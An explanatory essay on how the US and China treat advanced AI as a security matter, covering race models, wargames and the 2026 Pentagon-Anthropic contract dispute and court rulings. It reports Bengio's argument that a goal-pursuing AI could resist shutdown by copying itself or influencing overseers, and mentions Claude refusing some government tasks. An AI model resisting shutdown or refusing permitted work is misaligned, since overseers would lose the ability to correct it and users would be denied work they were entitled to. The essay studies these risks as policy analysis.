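# How governments and militaries are likely to respond to advanced AI, and what that means for safety strategy

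## Why do governments treat advanced AI as a security matter, and what can they do about it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. To do so, they need a great deal of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.

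For years governments mostly watched AI development from the outside. By the end of November 2026 the US government had a plan to give every soldier access to the newest models, a scheme to inspect some models before release, tighter limits on chips for China, and an agreement with Beijing to set up a line for reporting AI incidents. Moves like these matter for any safety strategy, meaning a plan for which safety measures to pursue, and through whom, to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. For example, a developer that plans to withhold a dangerous model needs to know whether its government will support the decision or demand a copy.

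### Power and danger

Officials in the United States and China see AI primarily as a prize. On its page for the *AI Action Plan*, the White House says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards. In 2017, China's State Council set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. US intelligence agencies wrote in their March 2025 threat assessment that China wants to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by Nukta.

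*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior security figures to identify three ways AI can affect national power. AI can change a state's ability to project force and deter attack. It can change which resources a state needs to be strong, if compute becomes as necessary as industry. And it can change how well a state's intelligence agencies understand its rivals.

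Their example of the first route concerns submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would cover a century of ordinary progress by 2040, while navies would still be taking delivery of submarines they had designed for the old pace. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because nobody can find them, so better sensors would weaken the deterrent. The example is not a forecast, and none of the people interviewed felt able to predict what AI will do. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb the technology.

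The same officials also see a danger. On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave the Senate the intelligence agencies' view in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*. She expected AI to speed up cyber operations for both attackers and defenders, and cited an August 2025 case in which criminals used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and emergency services. She said AI could help design weapons and had already influenced targeting in recent wars. She also called it critical that humans stay in control of machines that might act against Americans' interests on their own. For a long time, only a small group of researchers had that last worry. Gabbard gave it one sentence and did not estimate how likely it is, but it is now part of the annual threat testimony.

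The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that an AI pursuing almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it that aim, because it will do better at its goal if it keeps running. It could try to prevent a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or influencing the people in charge. Bengio adds that developers have no highly reliable method for building an AI that is sure to be safe. He also warns against treating the dangers one at a time, since a country that rushes to build AGI for fear of its adversaries makes a loss of control more likely.

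In Washington, a new cyber capability turned general concern about AI into policy. In April 2026, the US developer Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos model, which could find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI soon announced a cyber model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the two systems reshaped the administration's approach. Even so, on 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) recounts. He signed a version on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model before its wider release, but the final text allows only up to 30, apparently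 because of fear of losing the race.

### The security dilemma and decisive strategic advantage

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind, even if no one wants a war. In the submarine example, if the United States improved its sensors purely to guard its own coast, China would still see its submarines becoming easier to find, and would have good reason to build more missiles or speed up its own AI research. The United States would then see a Chinese build-up and feel less safe itself.

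A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can defeat or coerce every rival. In Bengio's example, the first company or state to control a superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to keep anyone else from getting one.

Scholars disagree about whether such a lead is possible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that nuclear weapons rule it out. He argues that a state could safely attack a nuclear power only by destroying the other side's arsenal in one blow. No amount of intelligence would let the attacker truly rehearse such a strike, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random or take systems off the network.

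This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover most states, which have no nuclear weapons to protect them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could lead to a preventive attack even if no breakthrough is coming. How governments behave may therefore depend more on what their leaders believe than on what is physically possible.

### What a state can do

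Buying AI is the mildest step a government can take in response to it. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its demands in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. It wants three million civilian and military staff to have the leading American models, and it wants each new model within 30 days of public release. Developers don't have to sell on these terms, but a customer that large can change what they choose to build and which conditions they attach to a sale.

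A government can also forbid certain sales or shut out certain suppliers. Export controls legally restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, and the new limits cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At home, the government can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk if it finds that the supplier endangers national security, which can bar the firm from government work.

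Compelling a company goes further, because the state tells it what to do with its own product. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private firms' production for national defence. A government can also order a model withdrawn. Two frontier models faced such an order in June 2026, separate from that month's executive order.

A government can also nationalise an AI company, taking ownership or direct control of the company or its assets. In soft nationalisation, the state gradually gains similar control through contracts, security rules, shareholdings and orders, without a change of ownership. In late 2024, Bengio thought outright nationalisation unlikely and instead sketched a partnership in which companies do most of the frontier work under a secure government umbrella and sell safe versions commercially.

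Sabotage is the harshest option, and it targets someone else's AI project. Mueller's examples range from cyberattacks to assassination. Many such acts could stay secret, which makes them tempting and hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Some strategists nevertheless expect states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

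A state can negotiate while taking any of the other measures, so negotiation does not fit on this scale of harshness. In September 2026, for example, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, in which the White House uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so US bodies with the phrase in their names do not deal only with superintelligence in the strict sense.) Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to cover good practice in testing advanced models as well as warnings of serious incidents.

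On 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military understanding into a written statement.

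The table below sets out who can use each instrument.

| Instrument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Department of War and intelligence agencies, with money from Congress | People's Liberation Army and state agencies |
| Restricting | Commerce Department for exports; Department of War for its own suppliers | Ministry of Commerce for exports; Cyberspace Administration for AI services open to the public |
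| Compelling | The president and agencies, under laws from Congress and subject to the courts | Party leadership and ministries; a law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work |
| Owning | The president and Congress | Central and local governments, often through state funds |
| Sabotaging | Military and intelligence agencies under the president | Military and security services under the party leadership |
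| Negotiating | The president, with the Treasury prominent in 2026 | Xi Jinping and the State Council |

In the US, authority over AI is spread across many agencies, and the government keeps adding new offices. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*, 2026). In November, the Justice Department announced a task force against the misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals (The National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). One agency may seek a US developer's cooperation while another investigates it, and the developer can take either to court. In China, the agencies answer to the Communist Party leadership, and a company has far less room to refuse the government's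 demands.

Most other states formally have the same instruments but much less to use them on. A middle power, a state with significant economic or military power but no frontier AI programme to match those of the United States or China, has to buy or rent frontier AI from abroad, and the seller's government can attach conditions. The US government wants other states to depend on American AI. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order Trump issued in July, made it policy to have American AI technology and standards adopted worldwide, both to strengthen alliances and to "secure our continued technological dominance". The November chip rules illustrate this dependence, since they cover data centres in third countries. A few places have leverage of their own. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines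 that print them.

### What safety measures need from governments

Safety measures include testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding its weights against theft, researching how to keep it under control, and, if those fail, not releasing it. Companies can do some of this alone, but for the rest they depend on governments for time, information, legal authority and restraint by rivals. In his proposals, Bengio asks governments for much the same things.

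A safety method helps only if it is ready before the system that needs it. Bengio wants large public investment to produce safe designs before any company reaches AGI. On a smaller scale, the cut from 90 days to 30 gave officials two fewer months to study a model and fix the weaknesses it exposed. Governments can also reduce the time available for safety work. The Department of War told its staff in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.

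A government cannot respond to a danger that only the developer knows about. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to those models. This is useful but limited, because participation is voluntary and the tests measure only cyber abilities. The scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

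Officials who know about a danger still need legal authority to act on it. Trump's order expressly creates no duty to obtain a licence or clearance before releasing a model. The NSA could conclude that a model was dangerous and still have no power under this order to delay its release. Other laws might provide that power, but using a law that Congress wrote for another purpose risks a lawsuit.

Restraint by rivals is the one need that no government can meet by itself. A state that slows its own developers loses ground if its competitors carry on, which was Trump's stated objection in May. Seizing its AI companies might give a government information and authority, but a rival might take the seizure as the start of a crash programme and speed up. Promises of restraint help if each side can verify that the other is keeping them. In late 2024, Bengio found no reliable way to do this for AI. Jane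 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think verification is difficult because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need to see deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

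## Does military competition make safety harder?

A state or company that fears losing a contest for advanced AI has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. Writers on the subject rarely dispute this, but they disagree about how strong the pressure is, whether a country can escape it by getting far enough ahead, and whether the United States and China are in such a contest.

### The race model

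*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

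Each team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, µ, is large, the more skilled team usually wins anyway and gains little by cutting corners, but when µ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one.

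Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start at s = 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team comes out ahead by cutting, and the other team reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = 0.5, where half of all such races end in disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

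The general formula for this case is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so more teams or more enmity mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in four races.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
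|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, competition is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and if all the teams are weak, one that took those risks will win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to consider the second-place team, and it drops nearly all its precautions if that team is close behind. More teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

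In the model, the harmful information is about how capable a rival is. The model leaves out information about whether a rival is keeping its precautions, which inspectors could check, so this result is not an argument against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams which trust each other more could agree to move away from the equilibrium together.

The model is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size, and its percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that each unit of caution reduces speed by one unit, and that teams choose only once, so they can't learn from a near miss. In reality, some safety work also makes a product more useful, and a developer loses nothing by doing it.

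### Can a lead buy time for safety?

The same model also partly supports racing. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a level of precautions s = Δ/e, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes 0.2 of the possible precautions, and a leader that is 0.8 ahead takes 0.8. A government that expects its rivals to continue regardless might conclude that it should get far ahead, perhaps while holding them back with chip controls, and then use the lead to take more precautions. The support is only partial because the model assigns leads by chance and doesn't include teams racing to enlarge them.

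*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters a great deal who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Many also think that slowing AI down would slow safety work, because researchers need advanced models to study and may eventually use them to do the research.

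Supporters of a race to superintelligence mainly assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing even on these assumptions. A rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it was finished. The advantage would also have to come from a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Whoever did control it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American democracy.

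Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking an attack, and reject them all. If China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, there would be no one to race against. If the project depended on secrecy, its huge data centres would probably reveal it. And if China held off because it expected to win, it would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no lead to use for safety. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because the case for racing only because others are racing depends on a rival that is determined to win but far behind.

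If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons rule out a decisive advantage, a preventive attack is less likely, and states have much less reason to race.

The two sides also disagree about which game describes the states' situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead propose a trust dilemma, in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. In this game, a state does better by holding back if its rival does too, and on these payoffs it should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is greater than one in nine.

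That low threshold depends on the figure of 10, which expresses how bad Katzke and Futerman think a race would be. A president who thought loss of control unlikely would choose other numbers and could be back in the prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, if the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, a government concerned with national survival will build one.

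Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the racers' payoffs more modestly. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing still beats restraint if the rival races and ties with it if the rival holds back, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that one state's choice affects the other's. They argue that racing convinces opponents that they must race too, while a state that holds back can still deter them or offer an agreement. This is plausible, and they point to cooperation between the Cold War rivals, but a payoff table can't settle how governments behave.

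A stronger argument against the idea that speed helps safety is that racing gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If it doubles the pace of progress, a more capable generation arrives in half the time. Racing also makes tests much less useful, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can then hold it back, which is harder in a race.

A lead must also last long enough to use. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, based on a website where users vote between chatbots, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Votes on chatbots are a poor measure of military power, and the figures are too old to show the gap at the end of 2026. Theft is a more lasting problem, because a rival that steals the model weights and knows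 how to use them can eliminate a lead almost immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined effort by a powerful state.

When rivals can catch up quickly, racing gains little time for safety, but a leader that pauses alone may soon fall behind.

### What happens when people play it out

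Intelligence Rising is a strategy game, first developed in 2018, in which players run governments and technology companies competing for advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. A specialist in expert elicitation interviewed the three senior facilitators, who reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and cybersecurity strongly affected who stayed ahead. Katzke and Futerman draw on the same work for their claim that players who fall behind regularly turn to military force.

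These are the impressions of three people who ran the games, who may have nudged the players or remembered the most dramatic sessions best. The designers also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its rules make catastrophe possible. How often the simulated world ended badly is therefore weak evidence about the real one. The more informative finding is that players who had just been taught about the danger still found it hard to stop racing.

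RAND, an American research institute, runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants play senior US officials with about two hours to advise the president in a crisis. Rich Girven, a team member, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. RAND has since put the total in the hundreds on its page for the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

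The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learn that China's leadership has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even though these would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

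The players disagreed about which game they were in, much as the theorists do. In response to the same intelligence report, some moved towards racing and others towards a deal, depending on what they already believed about AI. The exercise can't show what Beijing would do, because the scenario fixes China's decision in advance and every player advises the American president. Six sessions are also too few to estimate how often a real administration would choose to race.

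### Are the United States and China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing to AGI when its main aim in AI development is to get there before others. They saw no such race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their model weights. In 2024, an American commission on relations with China had urged Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Under the US measures of 2026 described so far, the government instead buys, tests and restricts models that private companies build.

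AI companies are competing to build more capable systems, and the White House also speaks of a race. The American and Chinese militaries emphasise AI that helps them fight, which doesn't require superintelligence. The Department of War's January memorandum is largely a plan for adopting AI, and its projects include agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles. China's People's Liberation Army describes its goal as "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up surveillance, targeting and command and steers unmanned weapons.

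China's leaders use the language of rivalry, but they are also interested in putting AI to practical use. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The official headline on his remarks, which Abiri cites in translation, also called for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications". That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set its main targets for how widely the country uses AI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor visible spending supported the view that China was racing to AGI.

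On this evidence, wide adoption looks like Beijing's main goal, but the evidence has gaps. Abiri warns that China's internal debates are hard to see from outside, and Chinese companies may have larger ambitions than their government. DeepSeek, for example, says it is pursuing AGI. A secret state project is possible, though it would be hard to hide for long if Katzke and Futerman are right about the size of the data centres it would need. The push for adoption could also turn into a race if officials came to believe that the next generation of models would decide the military balance.

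Abiri lists several scholars who reject the term "arms race", including Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who argued in *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI did not fit the term's usual meaning. Stefka Schmid and colleagues have considered "innovation race" as an alternative. Scharre also warned that militaries that believe they are in an arms race may cut their testing short, so the choice of words matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country racing an imagined competitor to AGI may create a real one.

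Military competition can be dangerous even without a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that fast autonomous weapons and AI-assisted decisions would leave commanders less time to check a warning or call the other side. If a government suspects that AI can locate its missiles and submarines, it may put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The Department of War has said it prefers speed to perfect alignment, which is direct evidence that competition is weakening the case for caution inside a military, whatever China is trying to build.

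### Race talk as an argument against rules

Even an imaginary race can affect policy. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. In 2025, US Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law. OpenAI and Google asked the federal government for relief from state rules, citing national security or competition with other countries.

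Abiri finds a narrower version of this pattern in China. When the government issued its generative AI rules in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement for companies to obtain a licence in advance, which would have slowed developers down. It kept the security assessments and strict content controls that protected the party's authority. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about motives is more circumstantial than in the American case.

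He argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if safety rules really slow developers down, and if being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong. His case against a lasting lead is the best supported, although it relies on the chatbot figures from early 2025. Much of his evidence that safety rules don't really slow developers down comes from studies of environmental regulation, which have generally found small effects on competitiveness. Those findings may not apply well to AI, because having to delay a model may affect a developer differently from how installing filters affects a factory.

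It is also hard to know how much the race argument affects regulation by itself. Companies have commercial reasons to oppose regulation and would probably do so even without competition from China. But the argument gives politicians a patriotic-sounding reason to agree with them, and it can weaken a rule without defeating it. The shortened testing period in Trump's June order is an example. To justify that cut by competition, the administration would need to show that the United States could have lost its lead by testing for another 60 days.

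## What happens when a military wants a model without the developer's limits?

In the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth asked for quick access to new models and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. That clause conflicts with developers' usage policies, which list what customers agree not to do with a model. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military under such a policy and refused to drop two of the policy's limits. The government responded with hard power, meaning a state's ability to get its way by force, law or economic pressure instead of persuasion.

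### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The defence department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, set out this undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same maximum value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

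Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce either limit. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

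In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses about those two with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

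Suspicion grew in the meantime. According to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports also claimed that questions from Anthropic made officials fear the company would try to restrict them. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor about one operation. Before the department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

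### Who decides what a model may do?

The department argues that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier cannot add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael, objecting on more practical grounds, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit, which a commander could hardly do during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

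The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In February, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he said that Claude could not yet run them reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address, and Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered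 to help the department move to another supplier.

Even if the department wanted to do neither thing, a contract forbidding both could still restrict it, because the two sides meant different things by human involvement. Department policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The policy permits such weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which then operates alone. The department could therefore use a weapon that was consistent with Parnell's promise but broke Anthropic's limit. As of April, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute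 was about what it would be allowed to do in the future.

The department has a strong claim to authority, since few people would want a company's staff to approve or forbid individual strikes. But that claim does not resolve the concern about reliability, because a model can fail at a task even when the use is lawful.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

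Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators called this position "incoherent and extreme". A company can hardly be so dangerous that the military must remove its product and also so essential that the military must seize it. Still, the two threats worked together as pressure on Anthropic, because the first put its revenue at risk and the second implied that its limits might be removed even if it refused to lift them. Hegseth chose the designation rather than the 1950 Act, so the lawsuits do not settle whether the Act lets a government remove the conditions on a supplier's product.

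Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that relied on it, including the Department of War, six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change.

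Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude for payroll.

Anthropic did not receive formal notice until 4 March, when Hegseth's letter arrived, and a defence official confirmed the designation to the press on 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

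### The laws behind the designation

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress wrote the first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on or degrade it. The department's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

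To exclude a supplier, the secretary must consult the relevant officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The exclusion covers sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Section 3252 gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. According to notes published by Lawfare, a government lawyer conceded at a later hearing that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchases the statute covers.

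The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Quartz (2026) describes both laws as tools against foreign adversaries and Anthropic as the first American company to receive the label.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one for each statute. The California case also challenged Trump's order, and Judge Lin issued an injunction in it on 26 March. The injunction suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but left the department free to choose other suppliers.

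On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the two decisions meant that civilian agencies could use Claude again, but defence contractors could not use it in their work for the department, MeriTalk explained. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

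Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of section 3252.

The department's whole written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that an installed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. The department's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a future model before delivering it. Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened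 to compel Anthropic to supply the department days before the designation, kept negotiating after it, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under the other law on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the Act requires a finding of malice. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic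 had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but they differ on how closely a judge should examine a secretary's distrust of a supplier. Lin compared the stated fear with what officials were doing at the time and found it unconvincing. The appeals court majority deferred far more to Hegseth's judgement.

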